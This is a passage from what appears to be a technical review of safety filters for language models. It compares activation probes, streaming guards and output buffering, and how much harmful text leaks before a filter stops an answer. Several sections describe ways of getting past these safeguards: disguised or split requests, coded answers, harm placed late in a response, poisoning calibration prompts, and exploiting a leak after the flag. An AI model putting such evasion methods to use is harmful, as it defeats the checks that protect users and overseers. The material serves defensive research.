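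The selected probe and the prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had different strengths, as Anthropic's detectors did. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, but it missed about twice as many escalating conversations as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined them in a cascade. The probe alone classifies cases where its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. With Flash handling about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than either alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe never blocks an answer without a second check.

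### Deliberate pressure

Google's results give little support to the idea that internal states are hard to fool. For the disguised attacks in the table, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work each harmful request into a story, and checked that the target model's reply was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these attacks. The researchers did not have the attacking model search for the probe's weaknesses, because a version that revised its prompts over several rounds worked little better. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

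*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found that a probe on one open model caught every attack of two kinds, but only 65% of variants selected to lower the probe's score. A model can evidently help with a disguised attack without producing the activations that a probe was trained to associate with harm. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned in 2025 that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model being attacked.

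Disguising a request does not always help the attacker, though. Kramár and colleagues cite work by Youstra and colleagues in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests written in cipher. Such requests are closer to the teapot example than a story is. Anthropic's production system also held up well against human testers, but it combined a probe with a text classifier, so the results do not show how well the probe would have done alone.

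### When the model changes

A probe fitted to one model's activations can be reused on closely related models, so critics are partly wrong to object that developers must fit a new one for every release. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors made by further training. The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, even though the direction in activation space that separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

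*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a way to translate activations from unrelated models into a shared format. Probes trained once in that format performed almost as well as probes fitted to each model separately, but someone still has to make a translator for each new model.

A filter with a fixed threshold needs stable scores as well as good ranking. If a model update raises every score by 2, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but many harmless prompts may now be above the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the underlying models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while a standard measure of ranking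 barely changed.

In a system like Anthropic's, such a shift would send more traffic to the compute-heavy classifier. It would also affect which answers the system blocks, because the probe's score makes up more than half of the final score.

Shire and Kim brought the probe's false-positive rate back to its target after a model update by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. This required no new labels, but the provider has to protect the stored prompts. When the researchers replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts chosen to score highly, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

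Smaller changes seem to matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that probes on prompts kept working when the server processed a different number of requests at once or used less precise arithmetic. Typing errors have a larger effect. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo shifts the activations sharply at the misspelled token, but that the shift fades quickly over the following tokens.

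### Who can use a probe

The need for access to activations is harder to overcome. A business that rents a model over the internet depends on whatever probe the provider has installed, though it can still put its own text classifier between the model and its users.

People who download an open-weight model can read every activation, and a few hundred labelled examples are enough to train a simple probe. But anyone who wants harmful answers can run the model without the probe, just as they can run it without a guard model.

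## Whether an unfinished answer can be judged

The four positions differ first on how well a filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones on the same subject when it has only the prompt and the first part of the answer. The question applies both to filters that read text and to those that read activations.

An unfinished answer is hard to judge when harmful and harmless answers share a subject. A filter needs only a few words to tell a poison recipe from a soup recipe, but a poison recipe and a toxicology lesson may share their first three sentences. As long as two answers to a prompt are identical, a filter that reads only text must give them the same score. It can only estimate how often such an opening leads to harm. Supporters of streaming classifiers expect the answers to diverge early enough for a good classifier to stop the harmful one, while supporters of buffering prefer to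 wait for more text. Supporters of probes hope that the model's activations differ before the words do.

### What an F1 score measures

Most studies of streaming guards, including the SentGuard study, report F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the guard flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

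Suppose a test contains 100 harmful answers, and a guard flags 90 answers, 72 of them harmful. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 72%, and its F1 score is 75.8%. Very low precision or recall lowers the F1 score sharply, so a guard with 100% recall and 10% precision scores only 18%.

A guard gets the same F1 score whether it stops a harmful answer at the fifth word or the five-hundredth. The score also depends on the share of harmful answers in the test. If half of them are harmful, a guard that flags everything scores 67%, so a score of 70% on that test would be weak evidence that a guard can tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

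### Labelling every token

The most direct way to train a guard for partial text is to label each token. Li, Sheng and colleagues did this for their Streaming Content Monitor, using a set of 29,000 prompts and answers called FineHarm. A language model marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, the researchers then labelled every noun, verb and adjective as harmful and all other words as harmless. This is crude, because if "The gardener hid the bloody rake in the old shed" is marked harmful, even "old" and "shed" get that label. The researchers also tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, but the results were worse.

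The monitor is a fine-tuned language model that reads the prompt and the answer so far and scores each new token. During training, a second component estimates the probability h that the complete answer is harmful. Training adds a penalty of −ln(1 − h + hm), where m is the highest score of any token, so the penalty is large when h is high but m is low. When h is 0.9, the penalty is 1.27 if m is 0.2 and 0.09 if m is 0.9. The penalty thus trains the token scores partly on how answers end.

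In use, the monitor stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens, which need not be adjacent. As the researchers increased k, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%.

Li, Sheng and colleagues claim that their monitor achieves an F1 score above 95% after reading only the first 18% of an answer on average. The score is the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. The largest version, with 7 billion parameters, reached 97.5%. The 18% applies only to harmful answers, because the monitor has to read a harmless one to the end before clearing it. Harmful answers in FineHarm average 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words, or nearly four sentences. That is early in the answer, but the harm could have begun well before then.

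Qwen3Guard-Stream, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, rates each token as safe, unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes separate components for the prompt and the answer. To find where a training answer turned harmful, the team cut it off at each token, had a model write several continuations, and had another guard model judge them. The team marked the harm as starting at the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe, provided that a language model confirmed it, and counted all earlier tokens as safe. The guard stops an answer after two unsafe tokens in a row.

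On six public benchmarks, the version with 8 billion parameters averaged an F1 score of 80.4%. A Qwen guard of the same size that reads complete answers averaged 83.6%, so judging partial text lowered the score by about three points.

### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Token labels are based on the assumption that an answer turns harmful at one definite point. StreamGuard, which *Predict, Don't React* introduced in April 2026, is instead trained to predict how risky it would be to let the answer continue. For each partial answer in the training data, four language models write four continuations each. Qwen3Guard scores the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1 for harm, and the average score is the training target. If 4 of the 16 continuations of "The gardener went to the shed because" reveal the murder and score 1, and the rest score 0, the target is 0.25.

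Anthropic's output classifier can learn much the same estimate, but only from many training answers that share an opening, whereas StreamGuard can derive it from a single opening but requires generating and judging all those continuations.

StreamGuard also stops after two unsafe tokens in a row. Its 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score of 81.9% on the six benchmarks, compared with 80.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. This gain is small, since Qwen's 4-billion-parameter guard scored 81.0% and the benchmarks contain many doubtful labels. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by one of their guards, they attributed 19% to wrong benchmark labels and 18% to differences over policy, with some overlap.

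The forecast also depends on which model writes the continuations. If that model often refuses partway through, a dangerous opening looks safe. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful answers in time when the researchers used only Llama 3 8B to write continuations, compared with 85.9% when they used only Qwen2.5 7B. A provider would therefore do best to sample continuations from models that behave like the one it is guarding.

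In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use written forecasts to prevent unnecessary stops. They start with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model and add a verifier, which is the same model with some extra trained weights. When the stream guard flags a token, the verifier summarises how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the whole answer, and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system stops the answer only if both classify it as unsafe. To train the verifier, the researchers cut answers off at random points and had GPT-4o write the forecasts and the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each forecast with the real continuation, and the researchers discarded poor matches.

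With GPT-4o as the guarded model, FreoStream reduced wrongful blocks on sensitive but harmless requests from 28.4% to 7.2% and attack success from 17.2% to 12.5%. The forecasts account only for the drop in wrongful blocks, because the verifier runs only after the stream guard flags something and so can't catch anything the guard misses. When Wang's team removed the verifier, wrongful blocks rose to 28.7%, while attack success fell slightly to 12.0%.

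The stream guard's better resistance to attacks comes from further training, which the researchers present as a way to pass on safety knowledge from the reasoning examples. However, they keep only the part of the reasoning examples' gradient that is parallel to the gradient from ordinary token labels. The reasoning examples can therefore change the size of each training step but not its direction, so most of the gain may come from more training on token labels.

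### Signals inside existing models

Kelp is an add-on with 20 million parameters that reads the guarded model's activations at each token (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Kelp*, 2025). It keeps a running memory, so weak evidence of harm can build up over a passage. Training needs only one label for each complete answer. It pushes the scores of the first ten tokens towards harmless and those of the last ten towards the answer's label. In between, it discourages scores that jump about or fall. Kelp stops an answer at the first token it flags.

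The researchers tested Kelp on answers that the guarded models had written themselves. With Qwen3-8B, its F1 score was 83.3% on prompts from WildGuard and 92.5% on prompts from S-Eval, both public safety datasets. Only 16% of the WildGuard answers were harmful, so a guard that flagged all of them would have scored 28%.

The results on prompts with images are less impressive. On one set, 119 of the 200 answers were harmful, so flagging everything would give an F1 score of 74.6%. Three rival probes scored almost exactly that, presumably because each flagged at least one token in every answer. Kelp did only modestly better, at 80.3%.

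Kelp also matched the Streaming Content Monitor on FineHarm (97.6% against 97.5%) without using the word labels. Those labels may therefore matter less than their cost suggests, if training controls mid-answer scores in some other way.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, look for signals inside a guard model instead of the guarded one. They take a Qwen guard built for complete answers and pass its activations through a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then measure how well each feature separates unsafe examples from safe ones:

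s = (mean if unsafe − mean if safe) / (standard deviation if unsafe + standard deviation if safe)

They typically keep the 32 features with the highest s. At each token, the guard multiplies the activation of each of these features by its s, adds up the results, and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. The method needs labels for complete examples but not for individual tokens, and the guard model needs no further training.

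NExT-Guard averaged an F1 score of 84.3% on answers from three benchmarks, compared with 77.0% for the best rival streaming guard. Its whole lead comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8% against 63.7%. It did about as well as that rival on the second benchmark and worse on the third. In the version of SafeRLHF that Lenin and colleagues used, 55% of answers are harmful, so a guard that flagged every answer would score 71%. The rival guards scored less than that, perhaps because their definitions of harm differ from the benchmark's.

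Kelp and NExT-Guard both read activations, but only Kelp reads those of the model writing the answer. If a model's activations indicate how its answer will continue, Kelp might detect this before it appears in the text. The model inside NExT-Guard only reads the text, so its activations can't contain any information about the answer beyond what is already in the text.

| System | Training signal | Stopping rule | Main result |
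|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences | k flagged tokens in total | F1 of 97.5% on FineHarm |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | The point from which most continuations are unsafe | Two unsafe tokens in a row | F1 of 80.4% on six benchmarks |
| StreamGuard | Average harm of 16 continuations | Two unsafe tokens in a row | F1 of 81.9% on the same six |
| FreoStream | Token labels and written forecasts | Stream guard and verifier agree | Wrongful blocks down from 28.4% to 7.2% |
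| Kelp | One label per answer, with a harmless start assumed | One flagged token | F1 of 83.3% on WildGuard prompts |
| NExT-Guard | Features chosen from labelled complete examples | Score above a threshold | F1 of 84.3% on three benchmarks |

Only the scores of Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard come from the same test, so the table does not rank the six systems.

### Where the harm begins

Researchers disagree about how early harm appears in an answer. Lenin and colleagues first trained their guard, HaloGuard 2.0, on a set that included 144,721 unsafe answers. They found that 97.8% were harmful from the first token and say that typical datasets are similar. Li, Wu and colleagues had a language model find the first harmful word in each of their samples. In only 1.25% of the samples was that word within the first ten positions. Fang and colleagues had people mark the harmful words in 300 answers.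 Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop these answers before the first marked word.

Much of this disagreement comes from how each team labels harm. Suppose the novel's chatbot writes, "To see why the rake matters so much, remember that the gardener killed the colonel." Each labelling method could mark a different word as the start of the harm.

| Labelling method | First harmful word | Position |
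|---|---|---|
| Every opening gets the answer's label (Anthropic's output classifier) | To | 1 |
| A model quotes the harmful passage, here the whole sentence (HaloGuard's first training set) | To | 1 |
| All nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence (FineHarm) | see | 2 |
| Most continuations are harmful (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | perhaps "that" | 10 |
| The first harmful word itself (Kelp's count and NExT-Guard's human markers) | gardener | 12 |

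HaloGuard's method can therefore label a sentence harmful from its first word when Kelp's method would label the first eleven words harmless. The 813 harmful answers that the StreamGuard team used to test timing also fit this explanation. The opening sentence was unsafe in 91% of them, but the first unsafe sentence usually began with neutral words.

The answers also differ. HaloGuard's harmful examples came from models with weakened safety training, which tend to comply at once, while Kelp's came from ordinary chat models. In one of the Kelp paper's examples, Qwen3-8B opens with a disclaimer that the exercise is purely hypothetical and gives the technical steps of an attack only later.

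The labels may also explain some of the early stops that Fang's team observed. Qwen3Guard-Stream learned to flag text once a harmful continuation was likely, and the Streaming Content Monitor learned to flag ordinary words in harmful sentences. Either kind of flag can come before the word that a person would mark. Fang and colleagues instead blame overfitting to keywords, which is also plausible. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it compared the overall distribution of stopping points with that of marked words. They also chose answers in which the harm was easy to locate.

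Stopping an answer early can be right. If the guard stops the chatbot at "remember that", the reader never learns who did it. But the chatbot might have continued with "the gardener was in Leeds that night", and a guard that stops at the same point in both cases has not distinguished the sentence that reveals the culprit from the one that doesn't.

### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

A guard can stop an answer early just because the prompt looked harmful. Lenin and colleagues warn that when nearly every harmful answer in the training data is harmful from the start, a guard can do well by judging the prompt, without learning to assess the answer.

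FineHarm's published totals allow an estimate of how well this shortcut would work. Harmful prompts led to 12,677 of its 12,837 harmful answers and 6,091 of its 16,245 harmless ones. The table compares two real models from the same study with an imaginary filter that flags every answer to a harmful prompt. Precision and recall are for harmful answers, and F1 is again the mean of the scores for harmful and harmless answers.

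| Filter | Precision | Recall | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary filter that judges only the prompt | 67.5% | 98.8% | 78.3% |
| 7B detector trained on complete answers, run at every token | 67.9% | 98.4% | 78.6% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.5% |

The 7B detector's results are almost identical to the imaginary filter's, which suggests that the detector was mostly reacting to the prompt. Its F1 score was 92.8% when it judged only complete answers.

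The Streaming Content Monitor did far better, so it must have used the answers, though it may not have needed to analyse them closely. FineHarm's harmless answers to harmful prompts average 163 words, compared with 416 for the harmful answers, and many of the harmless ones are probably refusals. Recognising a refusal from a phrase like "I'm sorry, but I can't" is much easier than telling a poison recipe from a toxicology lesson.

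The same shortcut can earn a high score on tests of timing. In one test of 813 harmful answers, a stop counted as timely at any point up to the end of the first unsafe sentence, so a guard that stopped every answer at the first word would have scored 100%. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of the answers in time and missed 4.9%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B stopped 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%.

The researchers also ran both guards on harmless answers whose wording resembled dangerous requests. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, so StreamGuard's better timing did not come from flagging answers indiscriminately. When the researchers trained StreamGuard on the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it stopped more harmful answers in time (95.1%) but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones (6.8%).

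### Two answers to one prompt

A tester can check whether a guard uses the answer by pairing each prompt with one harmful and one harmless answer on the same subject. The guard passes if it stops only the harmful one. A guard that relied entirely on the prompt would treat both answers alike and pass none of these tests. A guard that stopped each answer at random, with a 50% chance, would pass about a quarter of them.

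Lenin and colleagues ran this test on 332 pairs in which the harmful answer began harmlessly. The guard they had trained on their first dataset passed the test on only 13.9% of pairs. It stopped both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. When it stopped a harmful answer, it did so a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

In the 46 pairs where the guard treated the two answers differently, it stopped only the harmful one every time. This would be very unlikely if its verdicts didn't depend on the answers, so the researchers seem wrong to take it as a sign that the guard was judging the prompt. The better evidence for that shortcut is that the guard gave both answers the same verdict in the other 286 pairs.

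To correct this, the researchers generated 106,043 more answers, about half of them harmful. They paired each harmless answer with a harmful answer to the same prompt, similar in length and vocabulary. About half of the harmful answers began with harmless text. The researchers generated the two parts of these answers separately, so they knew exactly where the harm started, and they gave tokens near that point three times the usual weight in training.

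Two earlier attempts had gone wrong. In one, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts. This halved false positives but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to treat whole subjects as safe. In the other, different models wrote the harmful and harmless answers. The guard then passed 88% of the matched pairs, but its average F1 score on public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers suspect it had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

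A fair test therefore needs the same model to write both answers. A stricter version would also give both answers the same opening and check whether the guard waits until they diverge.

The released guard averages the weights of the original guard and a copy trained on the new pairs. It stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Its F1 score on six benchmarks is 83.6%, up from 72.8% for the original and level with the best guards that read complete answers. This comparison somewhat overstates its performance, because the researchers designed the new training data partly around the original guard's mistakes on those benchmarks, although they excluded the test items.

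Lenin and colleagues do not report how many matched pairs the released guard passes. Without that figure, its F1 score is weak evidence that it can separate two answers on the same subject. Streaming guards can clearly tell many harmful answers from refusals early, but that is easier.

Results from an earlier round of the same project suggest that averaging the two guards can weaken detection of harm that begins partway through an answer. An equal average detected 47.6% of such harm, while the guard trained on matched pairs detected 72.6% by itself. But the average had the higher F1 score on the benchmarks, 81.0% against 76.3%, so a provider choosing by F1 would have picked it even though it missed more than half of the answers that turned harmful partway through.

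## How much harmful text gets out before the filter acts

Even an accurate guard may let some harmful text through before it stops the answer. The amount depends on how soon the guard detects the harm, how fast the model writes, how long the server takes to stop the stream, and how much text the system holds back before showing it to the user.

### Counting exposed tokens

A simple formula combines these quantities:

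exposed tokens = max(0, (s − h) + rL − b)

Here h is the harm onset, the position of the first harmful token, and s is the position of the token that triggers the filter. The model writes r tokens a second, and the stream stops L seconds after token s. The server always holds back the latest b tokens. If the result would be negative, the user sees no harmful text and the formula gives zero.

Suppose a filter triggers 40 tokens after the harm begins, the model writes 50 tokens a second, and the stop takes 0.2 seconds. The model writes 10 more tokens before the stream stops, so a user with no buffer receives 50 tokens of the harmful passage. A 32-token buffer reduces this to 18, and a 64-token buffer to none. A faster model writes more during the same delay:

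| Model's speed | No buffer | 32-token buffer | 64-token buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second | 50 exposed | 18 exposed | 0 exposed |
| 150 tokens a second | 70 exposed | 38 exposed | 6 exposed |

Part of the lag, s − h, comes from precautions against false alarms. The monitor built by Li, Sheng and colleagues waits for a set number of flagged tokens before it stops an answer. In their dataset, about a third of the words in harmful answers are labeled harmful, and these are spread fairly evenly, so waiting for ten of them would take about 30 words.

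The delay L can also include more than the time needed to send a stop signal. The exchange classifier of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reads tokens in batches, so it may not check a harmful token until the rest of the batch arrives. If the server releases no text until the check on it has finished, L doesn't affect how much harmful text gets out.

A filter that reads only finished answers has the longest lag. *SentGuard* stopped unsafe answers an average of 64 to 451 tokens before their end, depending on the benchmark. Users would have received those tokens too if a product had streamed the answers and checked them only at the end.

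Microsoft's 1,000-character guarantee for its asynchronous filter limits the combined lag and delay to roughly 285 tokens, at 3.5 characters a token. To hide that much text, a developer would need a buffer of about the same size, which would take 5.7 seconds to fill at 50 tokens a second.

### How late streaming filters react

*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) measured the lag of three streaming filters on 813 unsafe answers. The filters were the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model; SingProbe, an activation probe from the Chinese company Ant Group; and the paper's own system, ToRA, which runs a lightly modified version of the guarded model's upper layers alongside the originals. The researchers set each filter's threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of safe answers, then repeated the test with a limit of 1%.

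| Filter | Caught at 5% limit | Median lag at 5% limit | Caught at 1% limit | Median lag at 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |

These lags are short. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and takes 0.2 seconds to stop, even a 17-token lag exposes only 27 tokens, which a 32-token buffer would hide. Some answers have a much longer lag than the median, but the larger problem is unsafe answers that the filter misses entirely, which a buffer can't hide. At the 1% limit, the best filter missed 39% of unsafe answers.

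The figures may overstate how much harmful text gets out, because the researchers measured the lag from the start of the first unsafe sentence, which often begins with neutral words.

A provider should measure lag separately from accuracy, because a filter that catches more unsafe answers can still expose more text before it acts. A pilot version of ToRA, trained without labels for where the harm began, caught 85.0% of unsafe answers at the 5% limit, slightly more than the final version, but its median lag was 25 tokens instead of 5. All these results come from replayed answers and filters built on or around very small models, so larger systems may behave differently.

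### Anthropic's measurement of leakage

The most direct published measurement comes from Sharma and colleagues, who tested Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The system blocked 96.70% of the attempts.

The researchers then checked whether the blocks came early enough. For each attempt the output classifier stopped, they cut the answer at the first token whose score exceeded the threshold. They had a language model compare the remaining fragment with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question. It judged 117 fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

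The system never blocked the other 330 attempts (3.30%), so the user would have received the whole answer each time. There were nearly three times as many of these as late stops. Some of the answers may have been useless to an attacker, but if all were harmful, then together with the late stops, 4.47% of attempts would have produced harmful text. Buffering could have helped only with the 1.17% that were stopped late, so catching more attacks could have prevented more harmful text than stopping them sooner.

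However, the 1.17% is a share of all 10,000 attempts, including those that the input classifier blocked before the user could see any answer. The share of stopped answers that leaked harmful text is therefore higher, but unknown. If the output classifier stopped 1,000 answers, for example, 117 harmful fragments would mean that nearly 12% of its stops came too late. The input classifier probably did most of the blocking, since adding it alone reduced the success rate on a separate sample of attacks from about 14% to 2%.

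The test also set L to zero, as if the stream stopped instantly. At 50 tokens a second, a delay of 0.2 seconds would have added 10 tokens to every fragment. The result also depends on one language model, which might miss a useful detail in half a paragraph or classify textbook chemistry as dangerous. Sharma and colleagues had the second problem with their grading rubrics, which sometimes failed to separate general information from usable instructions.

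Anthropic's 2026 tests on stored jailbreaks did not measure leakage, because any flag counted as a successful defence, however late it came. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate. If the ratio of late stops to misses were the same as in the 2025 test, the 1.4% success rate against their best probe would rise to about 1.9%. Tests with live attackers don't have this problem, because a tester can submit only text that the system sent.

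*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) measures video filters by how many harmful frames viewers see, which accounts for both late stops and misses. Without a filter, viewers saw an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81. When a video language model checked every chunk, they saw 0.91. When a guard that needs less compute chose which chunks the model should check, they saw 2.35, and the checking used a fifteenth of the compute. A similar count of harmful tokens would make text filters easier to compare than separate figures for accuracy and lag.

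### The 128-token error

Before the 2025 test, Anthropic had offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype of its classifiers. One report seemed to describe one. Anthropic investigated and found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a deployment error had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

At 50 tokens a second, that is a delay of about 2.6 seconds, or about 75 words. That is enough for a short answer or one step of a procedure. An attacker who noticed the error could have asked for one step at a time and collected the text that arrived after each flag.

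Anthropic's later measurement of leakage could not have revealed such an error, because the researchers cut the answers themselves instead of recording what a user's computer received. A test of the classifier alone would also have missed it, because the classifier worked. To find such a fault, a provider has to run requests that should trigger the filter through the complete system and count the tokens that arrive after the flag. It should repeat the test when its server software changes, since an update could introduce the same fault without affecting the classifier. Sharma and colleagues likewise concluded that providers should test their deployment infrastructure as well as their classifiers.

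### When a fragment is harmful

A few words can cause harm. A slur offends as soon as someone reads it, and even part of a password can help an attacker. If a password consists of twelve random lower-case letters, revealing the first six leaves about 309 million possibilities, few enough for a computer to try. A filter for secrets should therefore hold back the whole string from its first character, as the system built by Xie and colleagues does for its marker strings.

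Strings that the developer can specify exactly are the easiest case for a streaming filter. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* describes a filter whose releases exactly match those of a specified buffering system. That guarantee covers only a narrow set of declared patterns, and the filter cannot recognise paraphrases of them.

For a long procedure, the harm from a partial answer depends on what else the reader knows. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which someone must complete every step of a scientific process, with a 95% chance of completing a step given detailed instructions and a 5% chance given little or no help. In a ten-step process, someone with instructions for every step has a 60% chance of success. Someone with instructions only for step 3 has about a two-in-a-trillion chance. But for someone who already has instructions for the other nine steps, adding step 3 raises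 the chance from 3% to 60%.

This model is meant only as an illustration. Real steps differ in difficulty, and people can recover from some mistakes by asking further questions. Still, it explains why a provider might tolerate an occasional leak in one domain but not in another, and why repeated leaks are more serious than a single one, since an attacker can combine the fragments.

Graders also have to decide how much of a harmful answer a fragment must contain to count as harmful. In the main automated tests of the 2025 classifiers, a jailbreak counted only if its answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in unguarded answers, including at least two harmful ones. A fragment that gave only one exact temperature would not have counted, even if an expert lacked only that detail.

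Some text is harmful only in combination with what came before it, which makes it hard to locate where the harm begins. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that single tokens often have no stable safety label for this reason. Ant Group's researchers therefore had a language model reassess the answer so far each time a sentence was added. They placed the onset of harm at the start of the sentence that first made the answer unsafe.

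This is a sensible rule for training a filter, but it can undercount the harmful text that gets out. If the purpose of a procedure becomes clear only at step 4, the rule places the onset there. If the filter stops the answer at that point, the formula counts zero exposed tokens, even though the user already has three steps. The video researchers found a related problem. When the guard that uses less compute decided when to check, viewers saw an average of 0.32 frames of pornography, but 3.89 frames of harmful actions that depended on the order of events.

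### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a product shows that reasoning, harmful details can reach the user even when the model then refuses, because it may have worked through the request first. A filter that starts screening at the first word of the answer would act too late to keep those details from the user.

Guards can screen both a model's reasoning and its answers, though not always equally well. In tests by Zibakhsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Stream had an F1 score of 81.7% on recorded reasoning, close to its average of 80.4% across eight benchmarks. SingProbe scored 74.3% on reasoning, below its average of 77.6%.

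Anthropic reduces the risk by hiding the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers never receive the raw reasoning. They can request a summary written by a different model, but recent Claude models omit it by default. A summary could still contain a harmful detail, because it is meant to preserve the main ideas. Classifiers may also refuse a request to repeat the reasoning in the answer, which would otherwise easily get around this protection.

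Anthropic screened the reasoning of at least one earlier model. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that when safety systems flagged the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the service encrypted some or all of it. The developer couldn't read the encrypted block but could send it back so the model could continue without losing context. Claude 4 models do not produce these blocks. Public documentation is less clear about whether a classifier reads the hidden reasoning of newer models.

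### What remains after a stop

Harmful text sent before a filter stops a streamed answer can remain in the final answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* instructs developers to discard any partial output after a classifier stops an answer. But developers can also use a fallback, which passes the blocked request to another model, often a less capable one. If the answer was streaming, the fallback model continues from the partial text, and everything the user has received stays in the answer, including any harmful fragment. If it was not streaming, the server drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again.

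A late stop is more serious when the model makes a tool call, which is a request for a program to do something, such as run a command or send an email. The harm then depends on whether the program acts before the filter does, and hardly at all on the number of exposed tokens, because nobody can recall an email once it has gone.

Anthropic streams the details of a tool call in pieces, so a program usually has to wait for the complete call before running it. But a complete call can arrive before the classifier stops the response, and the refusal notice comes only at the end of the stream. A program that runs each call as soon as it is complete may therefore act on a response that the classifier then refuses. The developer can avoid this by making the program wait until the response ends without a refusal.

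Under Anthropic's fallback rules, when a response is stopped partway through, the developer should remove the blocked model's calls to the developer's own tools from the conversation. Calls that Anthropic's servers have already completed stay in the conversation with their results. Removing a call does not undo anything the developer's program has already done.

Developers can also check a tool call before it runs. LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, offers an experimental add-on that applies Microsoft's content filters to an agent's tools as well as its model. These filters screen for problems such as harmful text, malicious instructions and copyrighted material, so they could still pass a command that is worded inoffensively but deletes the wrong folder.

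## Which placement holds up against deliberate attack

A filter that stops most harmful answers in ordinary use may still fail against a deliberate attacker, who can reword a blocked request, ask for the answer in a disguised form or start again, and needs only one method that works. Tests on stored answers can't measure this, because the attacker can't react to the filter. The best evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission and report what they find.

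### Four kinds of attack

One kind of attack splits harmful content into pieces that each look harmless. A reader of the detective novel might ask who had a key to the shed, who was out at nine and who stood to inherit, and work out the murderer from the three answers. This attack succeeds against a filter that judges each piece separately.

If an attack splits a harmful request into pieces but puts them all in one prompt, a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together is better placed to catch it than a prompt filter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable once the model starts to answer, because the reassembled pieces tend to resemble the coded messages that the classifiers had learned to block.

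The model itself can do well against a harmful request split over several messages, since it reads the whole conversation. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. Their system card describes a test in which a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced.

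None of the four positions helps if the attacker uses a separate conversation for each piece, because each safeguard works on one conversation at a time. The provider has to compare records afterwards. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests.

Another kind of attack disguises the answer so that it means little without the prompt, as when the novel's chatbot calls the gardener "the teapot". A classifier that reads both the prompt and the output is best placed to catch this, and one that reads only the output is worst placed. Holding the text back doesn't help if the filter can't interpret it. A probe on the model's activations may help, although Google's probe missed many requests disguised as stories.

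An attacker can also make the harmful content appear late. Refusal training acts mainly on the opening words of an answer, and a prompt filter finishes before the harm appears, but streaming classifiers and probes keep checking. In an Anthropic capability test that required Fable 5 to turn known software flaws into working exploits, its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns, so the opening message can't have triggered every flag.

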